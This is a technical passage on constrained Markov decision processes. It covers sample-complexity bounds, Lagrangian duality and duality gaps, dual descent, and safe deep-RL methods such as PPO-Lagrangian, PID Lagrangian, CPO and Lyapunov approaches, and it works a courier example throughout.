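For strict feasibility, the algorithm must tighten the budget by a margin Δ that covers the estimation error. One way to meet the tighter budget is to choose at the start of each run between two policies, using the minimum-cost policy with probability Δ/ζ and the true optimal policy otherwise. This brings the expected cost down to d − Δ or less. Switching loses at most 1/(1 − γ) in reward, so the expected loss is at most Δ/(ζ(1 − γ)). To keep the loss below ε, the margin must be no larger than about ε(1 −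 γ)ζ, and the cost estimates must be at least that accurate. Estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(N(1 − γ)³), so N must be about 1/((1 − γ)³Δ²), which gives the extra factors in the strict bound. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm can do substantially better.

The strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)ζ)². Halving ζ, the room within the constraint, therefore quadruples the strict bound on the number of samples. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.9, as for the courier starting in N, the factor is about 123. If the courier starts in R with probability 0.8, ζ falls to 0.1 and the factor rises to 10,000. At ζ = 0 the strict bound is infinite. This includes every problem with nonnegative costs and a budget of zero, the form that enforces safety at every step.

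The designer need not know ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show how to estimate it to within a factor of 2 using about SA / ((1 − γ)³ ζ²) further samples. Their guarantees are for an algorithm that solves the estimated problem as a sequence of ordinary MDPs, not as a linear program. According to Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, the best earlier bound for relaxed feasibility with an estimated model came from a linear-programming method, but it grew with S² instead of S.

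More recent work extends these results to other settings. Buckley and colleagues allow several budgets. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) treats models in which rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in k known features of the state and action. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers long-run averages, under an extra assumption about the variance of values. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) does not assume a simulator. The agent learns from episodes of H steps and has to reach a state before it can try an action there.

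| Setting | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| One budget | SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) |
| M budgets | M SA / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) | M³ SA / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) |
| One budget, k linear features | k² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | k² / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε² ζ²) |
| One budget, long-run averages | SA W / ε² | SA W / (ε² ζ²) |
| One budget, no simulator | SA H³ / ε² episodes | SA H⁵ / (ε² ζ²) episodes |

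Here W is the sum of a bound on how long the system takes to settle into its recurring states and a bound on how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost relative to the long-run average. The 2026 result is perhaps the most surprising, because its bounds have the same form as those with a simulator, with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). Its guarantee of zero violation applies to the policy that the algorithm returns at the end, but policies it tries along the way may exceed the budget. The M³ for several budgets is an upper bound, so the true growth may be slower. The factor 1/ζ² appears under strict feasibility in every setting.

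### How large a problem can be

The linear program has SA variables and S + M constraints besides x ≥ 0. For a model with 10,000 states, 10 actions and one budget, it has 100,000 variables and 10,001 constraints. The program is manageable if each action leads to only a few possible next states. If every state can follow every other, the transition table alone has a billion entries.

The main obstacle is that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe them. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds, and dividing each into ten levels gives 10¹² states. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the optimal value of the finite approximation converges to that of the original problem as the grid gets finer, but a sufficiently fine grid may still make the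 linear program too large to solve. Without a grid, the linear program for a continuous state space has infinitely many variables.

The number of samples available can become a limit before computing power does. For the model with 10,000 states and 10 actions, with γ = 0.99 (so that values range up to 100) and ε = 1, the relaxed bound is about 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under strict feasibility with ζ = 10, it is about 10¹³. The bounds for linear features do not depend on the number of states, but they require finding features in which the transition probabilities are at least approximately linear.

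## Solving by Lagrange multipliers

Value iteration can solve some models that are too large for a linear-programming solver, and learning algorithms work when the model is unknown, but both need an unconstrained problem. Lagrange multipliers turn a constrained problem into a sequence of unconstrained ones. The method subtracts λ ≥ 0 from the reward for each unit of cost and adjusts λ until the policy's cost matches the budget. Under mild conditions, the right λ gives exactly the best reward value achievable within the budget. Finding the best policy takes more work, because several policies usually tie for the highest penalized reward at that λ.

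### The Lagrangian and its dual

The Lagrangian combines the reward value and the cost value into one number:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d).

A policy over budget pays λ per unit of excess, and a policy under budget earns λ per unit left over. Since V_r and V_c are discounted sums over the same runs, they merge into one:

L(π, λ) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ c(s_t, a_t) ) ] + λd.

Because the term λd is the same for every policy, maximising L for a fixed λ means solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, which always has a deterministic optimal policy. With several budgets, each cost has its own multiplier.

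The dual function is the best value of L at a given price:

D(λ) = max_π L(π, λ).

For every λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is an upper bound on the optimal value of the constrained problem. The optimal policy has V_c ≤ d, so its L is at least its V_r, and D(λ) is at least that L. The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. For each policy, L is a straight line in λ, and the maximum of straight lines is a convex function, so any local minimum of D is also a global minimum. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the optimal value.

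For the courier, the best deterministic policy at any λ is either "always fast", with a Lagrangian value of 16.95 − 0.625λ, or "always slow", with 10 + 0.9λ. D(λ) is the larger of these two values. It is lowest where the two lines cross, at λ = 4.56, where it equals 14.1. The linear program gave the same value, so the duality gap is zero.

### Why the gap is zero

A zero duality gap is standard for convex problems, but a CMDP is not convex in the policy. Suppose policy A turns left at a junction, but would take a costly action if it reached the road on the right. Policy B turns right and takes the free action there. Both have a cost of zero, so both meet a budget of zero. A policy that averages their action probabilities turns right half the time and takes the costly action half of those times, so it exceeds that budget.

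For finite models, the explanation lies in the linear program over occupancy measures. Its dual is

minimise Σ_s ρ(s) v(s) + λd

subject to v(s) ≥ r(s, a) − λc(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every s and a, and λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed λ, the smallest v that satisfies these inequalities is the optimal value function of the MDP with reward r − λc. Minimising over v therefore gives D(λ), and minimising over λ as well gives the lowest bound. If a linear program has an optimal solution, its dual has the same optimal value, so the gap is zero.

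With continuous states or actions, the program has infinitely many variables and this theorem no longer applies directly. Paternain and colleagues handle this case by studying how the optimal value changes with the budget. Let P(b) be the best reward value achievable with budget b. In elementary terms, the argument has two steps.

First, P is concave. Suppose one policy is optimal for budget b₁ and another for b₂. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, the average of their occupancy measures with weights μ and 1 − μ is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward is the weighted average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the weighted average of the two budgets. Hence P at the weighted average of the budgets is at least the weighted average of P(b₁) and P(b₂).

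Second, a concave curve has a straight line that touches it at d and never goes below it. Let λ* be the slope of that line, which is not negative because a larger budget never reduces the best reward. For any policy π,

V_r(π) ≤ P(V_c(π)) ≤ P(d) + λ*(V_c(π) − d).

Moving the last term to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ P(d). This holds for every policy π, so D(λ*) ≤ P(d). The dual function is also never below P(d), so D(λ*) = P(d).

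The proof also shows that the multiplier λ* is the rate at which the best reward rises with the budget. For the courier, P(b) = 10 + 4.56b until b reaches 1.53, and then P stays at 16.95. Paternain and colleagues extend the result to parametrised policies such as neural networks, with a loss that shrinks as the parametrisation becomes more flexible.

### What Slater's condition adds

The touching line could be vertical if d is the smallest budget that some policy can meet, just as the curve √b has a vertical tangent at b = 0. Slater's condition rules this out by requiring d to exceed that minimum. In finite models, the gap is zero even without Slater's condition, because P consists of finitely many straight pieces, all with finite slopes.

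Even in finite models, though, Slater's condition gives a bound on the multiplier. Suppose a policy π̄ has a cost of d − ζ, with ζ > 0. The optimal value equals D(λ*), which is at least L(π̄, λ*) = V_r(π̄) + λ*ζ. Therefore

λ* ≤ (optimal value − V_r(π̄)) / ζ.

For the courier, with "always slow" as π̄, the bound is (14.1 − 10)/0.9 = 4.56, which is exact in this case. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the numerator is at most 1/(1 − γ), which gives the general bound 1/((1 − γ)ζ). Algorithms use such a bound to restrict their search for λ to a known interval.

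At a budget of zero, the bound disappears. The courier's dual function D becomes the larger of 16.95 − 1.53λ and 10, so every λ from 4.56 upwards is optimal. If no policy can meet the budget, D has no minimum and the search keeps raising λ forever, so states that cannot be kept safe need separate treatment.

### Why the right price does not give the policy

At λ = 4.56, "always fast" and "always slow" are both optimal for the courier under the reward r − λc, and so is every way of randomising between them. The constrained optimum, in which the courier rides fast 55% of the time in N, is one of these tied policies, so maximising r − λc alone does not identify it.

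Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that we should expect such ties. If the constrained problem can be solved only by randomising, then the optimal policies at λ* include both that randomised policy and a deterministic one, because the problem at λ* is an ordinary MDP and every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy.

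In one example, an agent moves between a base and two sites. From the base it can go to either site, and from a site it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. Choosing each available move with probability 1/2 solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step at the base, λ₁ at one site and λ₂ at the other. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy spends half its time at the base. If one multiplier is above 1 and above the other, the best policy stays at that site forever. At the optimal multipliers, λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, every step gives the same reward, so every policy maximizes the average reward.

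With one budget and a known model, the tie is easy to resolve. A policy that is optimal just below λ* has expected cost at least d, and one that is optimal just above λ* has expected cost at most d. We can choose between them at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that make the overall expected cost exactly d. Both policies attain D(λ*), so the mixture does too. Because the mixture uses exactly the budget, its V_r equals L, so it is optimal. For the courier, this is the 59% mixture found from the linear program. With several budgets there may be many tied policies, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that finding an optimal one among them is in general as hard as the original problem.

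### Dual descent and its oscillation

Dual descent searches for the price by moving down the slope of D. At a price λ, let π_λ be a policy that maximises L. The slope there is d − V_c(π_λ), so with step size η the update is

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η(V_c(π_λ) − d) }.

The price rises after a policy over budget and falls after one under budget. Starting from 0 with η = 2, the courier's prices are

0, 1.25, 2.50, 3.75, 5.00, 3.20, 4.45, 5.70, 3.90, …

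When the multiplier is below 4.56, the courier always rides fast, and the policy has a cost of 1.53. When it is above 4.56, the courier always rides slowly, and the cost is 0. A smaller step keeps the multiplier closer to 4.56, but the policy still switches between these two, so no single round produces a policy with a cost of 0.9.

The average over rounds does better. As long as the multiplier does not hit zero again, it equals η times the total excess cost so far. It cannot exceed 5.81 here, because it rises by at most 1.25 from a value below 4.56. After K rounds, the average cost is therefore over budget by at most 2.91/K, which is below 0.01 after 300 rounds. Such methods usually guarantee that a policy drawn at random from all the rounds has nearly optimal expected reward and nearly meets the budget.

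Lu and colleagues object that such a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy and that its guarantee holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. In the courier's case, about 59% of draws produce a policy that is 70% over budget, so if a factory drew one policy for each robot, most of the robots would be unacceptable.

The same averaging can hide violations during training. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two ways to add up violations. Weak regret adds the signed differences V_c − d, so a round under budget offsets a round over budget. Strong regret adds only the positive differences. After 1,000 rounds of the courier's dual descent, the weak total is below 3, while the strong total is about 370 and still growing at the same rate.

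In large problems, solving an MDP for each value of the multipliers λ takes a lot of computation. Primal-dual methods instead alternate between one step towards a better policy, usually along a gradient, and one step in λ. The policy therefore lags behind λ. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran such a method on the base-and-sites problem, the multiplier for one site passed 1 at about the 382,000th rollout, but the policy did not switch until about the 390,000th. The multiplier kept rising in the meantime, so temporary constraint violations were larger than when the agent already had a policy for each value of λ.

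### Making the last policy usable

To stop the flipping, the policy must change gradually as the price changes. One way is to make the charge per unit increase with the total cost. The augmented Lagrangian, which Müller and colleagues use, maximises

V_r(π) − (1/2η) max{ 0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d) }².

The penalty for an extra unit of cost is now λ + η(V_c − d) instead of a flat λ. At λ = 3.75 and η = 2, the penalty reaches 4.56 when the courier's cost reaches 1.30, so the best policy has that cost instead of 1.53. Maximising the objective is no longer an ordinary MDP problem, because the square of a total is not a sum over steps, but Müller and colleagues show how to do it by solving a sequence of ordinary MDPs.

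The algorithm learns an unknown model over K episodes of fixed length. The strong regret for both reward and constraints grows no faster than about √K, so the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size shrinks at least as fast as about 1/√K. The guarantee requires a known policy that satisfies every constraint by a known margin, and the agent repeats this policy during an initial phase. For a racing car that must stay on the track, the policy could be to drive very slowly.

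Another way is to reward randomness. The entropy of a policy in state s, −Σ_a π(a | s) ln π(a | s), is zero if the policy always takes the same action and largest if all actions are equally likely. Add τ times the expected discounted entropy to V_r, for a small τ > 0. The best policy for a given price is then unique and has

π(a | s) proportional to exp( Q(s, a)/τ ),

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in s and continuing optimally, with the entropy bonus at later steps included. As the price passes the point where two actions tie, their probabilities shift smoothly instead of jumping.

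Both remedies work quickly on the courier. The table uses η = 2 throughout and τ = 0.1 for the entropy bonus.

| Round | λ with entropy bonus | Cost | λ with augmented Lagrangian | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.52 | 0 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.25 | 1.53 |
| 3 | 2.48 | 1.47 | 2.50 | 1.53 |
| 4 | 3.63 | 1.26 | 3.75 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 4.34 | 0.91 | 4.56 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 4.37 | 0.90 | 4.56 | 0.90 |

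In both cases, the courier's final policy is to ride fast about 55% of the time in N, which is the optimal proportion. The entropy bonus lowers the final multiplier slightly, from 4.56 to 4.37, but doesn't change the policy, because the budget alone determines how often the courier can ride fast. In larger models, the bonus also makes the policy random in states where it doesn't need to be, which reduces reward in proportion to τ.

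### How fast the last policy converges

Lu and colleagues build their algorithm on the entropy bonus. Each round runs K steps of a policy-gradient method to improve the current policy on the MDP with reward r − λc, measures the resulting cost, and updates λ. At the end, the algorithm fixes λ, runs the policy-gradient method once more, and returns the resulting policy.

If K is large enough to solve each MDP accurately, gradient descent needs about 1/ε⁴ rounds to bring both the constraint violation and the entropy bias below ε. A multiplier whose dual value is within Δ of the minimum gives a policy whose violation is of order √(Δ/τ), so both errors are small enough when τ is about ε and Δ is about ε³. The slope of D changes at a rate of at most about 1/τ, so gradient descent needs about 1/(τΔ) rounds, which is 1/ε⁴ for these values.

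Adding a second regulariser, (μ/2)λ², to the dual function reduces this to 1/ε² when τ and μ are both of order ε. The dual function then curves upwards everywhere, so the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and about 1/(τμ) rounds suffice, up to a logarithmic factor. However, the regulariser also causes a small constraint violation that more rounds don't remove. At the new minimum, the slope d − V_c + μλ is zero, so the cost exceeds the budget by μλ. For the courier, μ = 0.01 would mean an excess of about 0.04.

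When K = 1, the algorithm becomes a primal-dual method. One policy step per round is enough because λ changes slowly, so the best policies for the old and new λ are close. In the proof, a step multiplies the sum of the old tracking error and the latest shift by at most (1 + γ)/2, which is 0.95 at γ = 0.9, so the error stays small if each change in λ is small enough. This gives a rate of 1/ε⁵. If the algorithm first solves the MDP accurately for the initial λ, the rate with K steps per round improves to 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K), which is 1/ε^3.5 for one step and 1/ε^2.75 for two.

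The comparison below follows Lu and colleagues in counting policy-gradient evaluations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. "Coverage" means that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. Even the courier example lacks coverage, because no run starts in R.

| Method | Budgets | Evaluations for error ε | Needs coverage | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated dual descent (2022) | several | 1/ε² | yes | must solve each MDP accurately |
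| Regularised primal-dual (2023) | one | 1/ε⁶ | yes | restricts the action probabilities |
| Regularised primal-dual (2024) | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | no | tasks of fixed length only |
| Augmented Lagrangian (2026) | several | 1/ε⁶ | yes | must solve each MDP accurately |
| Lu and colleagues, large K | several | 1/ε² | no | must solve each MDP accurately |
| Lu and colleagues, K = 1 | several | 1/ε⁵ | no | very small price steps |
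| Lu and colleagues, K = 1, accurate start | several | 1/ε^3.5 | no | must solve the first MDP accurately |

Some earlier methods need only about ln(1/ε) evaluations, but all assume coverage and have further conditions. For one, the rate holds only when ε is very small, and for another, it depends on constants that may be unbounded.

All of Lu and colleagues' results assume Slater's condition, and the rates in the table also assume that each policy is evaluated exactly. If the values are estimated, an error remains that depends on how accurate the estimates are. The same 1/ε^3.5 rate holds for policies built from a fixed set of features, provided the features represent action values to within about ε⁴.

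The proof requires a very small step size, which is τ(1 − γ)³ = 0.0001 for dual descent on the courier with τ = 0.1 and no second regulariser. At that step size, the multiplier would take nearly 70,000 rounds to reach 4.37 even if it always rose at its fastest rate, whereas it took six rounds with a step size of 2. In small experiments, the primal-dual version converged without oscillating and faster than five earlier methods, all with tuned settings. Lu and colleagues leave tests on large control tasks to future work.

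### Giving the multiplier to the policy

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues make use of the switching. They treat the multiplier λ as part of the state and train a policy π(a | s, λ) that is optimal for the reward r − λc at every λ in a range. The agent searches for the right λ during execution rather than training. It starts with λ = 0, acts for a fixed number of steps, raises or lowers λ according to the costs it has just incurred, and repeats this for as long as it runs.

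For example, suppose a courier must keep repairs below 9% of all steps in the long run. Riding fast earns 10 − λ over an average cycle of five steps in service and one in repair, while riding slowly earns 6 over six steps, so the two are equal at λ = 4. If the courier updates λ after every step with a step size of 0.1, a step in repair adds 0.091 and a step in service subtracts 0.009. λ therefore tracks how far repairs have exceeded the limit. When it rises above 4, the courier rides slowly until it falls back below 4.

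This gives a guarantee for individual runs. If some policy keeps every average cost strictly below its limit, and the costs in each period are an unbiased estimate of the current policy's average, then with probability 1 the run's long-run average cost stays within the limit. The expected average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where B bounds the difference between cost and limit at any step. Drawing one policy from a mixture at the start gives no such guarantee, since a courier who draws "always fast" spends 17% of steps in repair.

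Calvo-Fullana and colleagues tested the method on an agent that had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the four requirements. However, a long-run guarantee permits violations early on. Starting from λ = 0, the courier would ride fast for about 520 steps on average before λ first reached 4. The agent must also be able to measure its costs after deployment to adjust λ.

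### Where duality fails

The exceptions are easier to understand if we plot each policy as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical axis. The dual optimum is the highest point at cost d on any line segment joining two policies. With stochastic policies and a single budget on expected cost, some policy always attains that point. A duality gap appears if the set of policies or the constraint changes so that no policy attains it.

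The simplest example of a duality gap comes from allowing only deterministic policies in a finite model. The courier has two, with (cost, value) pairs (0, 10) and (1.53, 16.95), and the line between them has a value of 14.1 at the budget of 0.9. The dual value is still 14.1, because for every multiplier some deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian L. But the best deterministic policy within budget is "always slow", with a value of 10, so the gap is 4.1.

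In continuous spaces, the duality gap for deterministic policies can be zero again. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is zero if some deterministic policy satisfies the constraint with room to spare and no single state ever has positive probability, either as a starting state or as a next state. Under the second condition, deterministic policies attain every combination of reward and cost that stochastic policies do, because the randomness of the state can replace randomness in the policy. For example, if the courier's state included a fresh random reading of the engine temperature, the courier could ride fast whenever the reading was below its 55th percentile. The second condition is reasonable for physical systems with continuous noise, but it excludes noiseless simulators and tasks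 that always start from the same position.

Uncertainty about the model can also create a duality gap. In a robust CMDP, a policy must meet its limits under every model in a given set, and it is judged by the lowest reward it earns under any of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and γ = 0.5. In the home state the agent earns 1 per step and can either stay or try to leave. An attempt to leave fails with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after a success the agent spends one step away and returns. The constraint requires a minimum discounted time away. The agent earns least under the model in which attempts usually succeed, but spends the least time away under the model in which they usually fail. No single occupancy measure describes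 the policy under both of these worst-case models, so the argument for a zero gap no longer holds.

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 21/22 at a required time away of 1, but no policy in the example can guarantee more than 2/9, so the problem has no solution at that level. Their formulas do give a gap at attainable levels. For a required time of 0.1, the best policy tries to leave 42% of the time and earns 1.727, while the dual value is 1.755. The gap of 0.027 is small but confirms that duality can fail. The gap also depends on how the agent is allowed to randomise. If the agent makes a single random choice at the start, trying to leave at every opportunity with probability 0.45 and otherwise never trying, it meets the requirement and earns the full 1.755.

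Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a gap does not prove that every primal-dual method will miss the optimum, but they propose an algorithm without multipliers. It improves a constraint whenever the policy violates it and otherwise improves the reward. Its guarantee includes an error that grows with the size of the set of models.

Limits on the peak cost can produce much larger gaps. In an example by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, an agent can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or continue, for a reward of 8 and a cost of 0.5, with γ = 0.9. The expected peak cost, as computed by their recursion, must be at most 0.4. A policy that stops with probability p at each step has an expected peak of (1 − p)/2, so p must be at least 0.2. At p = 0.2 the agent earns 25.7. Stopping at once earns 4 at a peak of 0, and continuing forever earns 80 at a peak of 0.5. On the line between these two points, the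 reward at a peak of 0.4 is 64.8. The dual reaches this value at a multiplier of 152 (the published proof gives −152 because of a sign error), so the gap is 39.1.

This example averages the peak cost over runs, so at p = 0.2, 80% of runs still incur a cost of 0.5. If the limit of 0.4 has to hold on every run, the agent must stop at once and gets a reward of 4, while the dual value remains 64.8. This gap of 60.8 comes from the way the constraint is written. The same limit can be written as a budget of zero on the expected number of steps whose cost exceeds 0.4. Continuing forever then gives 80 − 10λ and stopping gives 4, so the dual value is 4, attained at any λ ≥ 7.6, and the gap is zero. When λ > 7.6, stopping is the only optimal policy, so in this case the multiplier identifies it.

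## Enforcing cost limits in deep reinforcement learning

Most convergence results for Lagrangian methods assume that the value of each policy is known exactly. An agent with a neural-network policy has only estimates from its latest batch of runs, and it changes the policy slightly before collecting the next batch. Any method for enforcing a cost limit therefore has to work with noisy cost estimates and partly optimised policies.

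The estimates are advantages. The reward advantage A_r(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, minus the value of following the policy from s. The cost advantage A_c(s, a) is the same difference for cost. Two further networks, called critics, learn the values the agent uses to compute these advantages.

### PPO and TRPO with a learned multiplier

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) increases the average advantage while keeping the new policy close to the old one. It limits the KL divergence between the two policies, averaged over visited states, to a small number δ. The KL divergence is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they separate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) achieves a similar effect with less computation. Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, such as 20%, changing it further in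 the same direction no longer increases the objective.

PPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its cost V_c.
2. Update λ by one step of dual descent, with step size η.
3. Take several PPO steps along the gradient of (V_r − λV_c)/(1 + λ).
4. Retrain the critics on the new data.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain that dividing by 1 + λ leaves the gradient's direction unchanged but prevents a large multiplier from causing a large, destabilising step. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed.

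The multiplier's starting value and step size η both matter. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tested TRPO with a learned multiplier on simulated robots. When the multiplier started at 1,000 instead of 0, the simplest robot stayed within its cost limit but could earn much less reward. Even with a high starting value, a four-legged robot stayed roughly within its limit only until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and its cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

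The effect of η can also depend on the optimiser. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) updates the multiplier λ with Adam, a standard optimiser that rescales gradients. Adam's first step has size η regardless of the size of the violation, so with a budget of 25, costs of 26 and 200 initially raise λ by the same amount.

### PID control of the multiplier

With the ordinary update, λ overshoots because it keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, even when the cost is already falling. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. They added the other two terms of a PID controller, a standard device in engineering:

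I ← max{0, I + (V_c − d)}

λ = max{0, K_P(V_c − d) + K_I I + K_D max{0, V_c − previous V_c}}.

The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current excess. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds to a rising cost even before it reaches the budget. Setting both weights to zero gives the ordinary method.

Suppose the budget is 25, the cost falls from 35 to 30, and I is 100 after the measurement of 35. With K_I = 0.01 alone, λ rises from 1.00 to 1.05. Adding K_P = 0.1 makes λ fall from 2.00 to 1.55, so the penalty weakens as soon as the cost drops.

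In tests on four tasks, the proportional term reduced total violations during training for every K_I below 0.1. A large K_I on its own also removed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extreme values and the agent earned less reward. The derivative term prevented the cost from overshooting the budget on a task where the other two terms did not.

The right weights still depend on the units of reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the optimal λ is ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues therefore multiply the cost gradient by the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. With this correction, learning was nearly identical when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

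Researchers are still working on the multiplier. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) updates the multiplier with a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances to the cost, and shows that the PID and ordinary updates are special cases of this method. The method was tested only in simulation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) combines an augmented Lagrangian with a diffusion model, which generates actions by gradually removing noise. It reports that the multiplier is steadier than with a standard Lagrangian, but its training time on Safety Gym was 28.6 seconds, compared with 10.5 for a simpler method with a learned multiplier.

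### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds the budget into each policy update. It starts from an exact formula for the cost of a new policy π′ in terms of the old policy π:

V_c(π′) = V_c(π) + Σ_s m′(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_c(s, a),

where m′(s) is the discounted time that π′ spends in state s. The agent has no data from π′, so CPO replaces m′(s) with m(s), the time that π spends there. The update then chooses π′ to

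maximise Σ_s m(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_r(s, a)

subject to V_c(π) + Σ_s m(s) Σ_a π′(a | s) A_c(s, a) ≤ d and average KL divergence ≤ δ.

This approximation works well in the courier example. Under the starting policy, "always slow", the courier spends all 10 units of discounted time in N, and riding fast has a cost advantage of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The predicted cost of riding fast with probability p is 1.8p, so the budget of 0.9 allows p = 0.5. The true cost is lower, at 0.83, because time in repair leaves less time for riding fast. If we ignore the KL limit, a second update raises p to 0.549, almost exactly the optimum.

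The prediction can also be too low. Suppose the current policy almost never turns right at a junction, but takes a zero-cost action when it does. A new policy that turns right and then takes a costly action has a predicted cost near zero, because the formula weights the right-hand road by how often the current policy visits it. The KL limit prevents such a large change in a single update.

For a neural network, CPO simplifies the problem further. Let x be the change in the network's parameters, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, and H the matrix that describes how the KL divergence curves around the current policy. CPO solves

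maximise gᵀx subject to V_c − d + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ.

The solution is a multiple of H⁻¹(g − λb). TRPO with a learned multiplier moves in a direction of the same form, but CPO computes λ from scratch at every update instead of adjusting the previous value. A line search then shortens the step until the new policy satisfies the constraints, as estimated from samples.

Sometimes no step within the trust region is predicted to meet the budget. The largest predicted reduction in cost is √(2δ bᵀH⁻¹b), so if δ = 0.01 and bᵀH⁻¹b = 200, one update can reduce the cost by at most 2. A policy that is 3 over budget then has no feasible update. In this case CPO ignores reward and takes the step that reduces the predicted cost most,

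x = −√(2δ / (bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

again followed by a line search. It repeats this until a feasible update exists. If no policy the network can represent meets the budget, the agent never returns to improving reward.

### What CPO's bound guarantees

Achiam and colleagues prove that a policy that solves the update exactly satisfies

V_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99/0.0001, or about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound excludes nothing. In their own experiments δ was 0.01 and γ was 0.995, which gives an excess of about 5,600ε, while the budgets were between 0.1 and 10.

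Reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 and ε = 1 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller than the value in the experiments, and would make learning extremely slow. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends the analysis, notes that its own bounds also loosen as γ approaches 1, and that neither its bounds nor CPO's account for errors in estimating advantages and costs.

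Yet CPO kept costs close to the limit in all of Achiam and colleagues' tasks. A plausible explanation is that small updates usually make the prediction accurate, and the agent measures its cost again before each update, so errors do not accumulate. The bound does not explain the result. Achiam and colleagues also created a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps to the cost. This improved compliance, although CPO nearly met the limit without it.

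### Projection and first-order successors

CPO takes a lot of computation because it solves equations involving H, which has as many rows as the network has parameters. It also has to balance reward and cost in a single step. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO, 2020) first takes a TRPO step for reward alone and then moves to the nearest policy that meets the approximate cost limit, measuring distance either between parameters or by KL divergence.

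*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) (FOCOPS) avoids H. If the current policy is within budget, the best update over all possible policies, not just those the network can represent, has the form

π′(a | s) proportional to π(a | s) exp( (A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a)) / τ ),

where τ is the multiplier for the KL limit. FOCOPS then trains the network to imitate this policy, using only ordinary gradients. It reports better performance than CPO on a set of continuous control tasks. Both methods remain in use as baselines, for example in *CSPO* (2026).

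### Turning the budget into a limit at each state

A budget applies to a whole run, while a policy chooses one action at a time. Lyapunov functions connect the two. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start with a baseline policy that is within budget and construct a function ℓ that is at most d at the starting state. They then consider only policies that satisfy, at every state,

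expected cost now + γ × expected ℓ at the next state ≤ ℓ(s).

(Their version has no discount because their tasks end.) Applying the inequality repeatedly shows that the cost value of such a policy never exceeds ℓ, so the policy meets the budget. For a given ℓ, each inequality is linear in the action probabilities at one state, so the agent can choose the best probabilities there by solving a small linear program.

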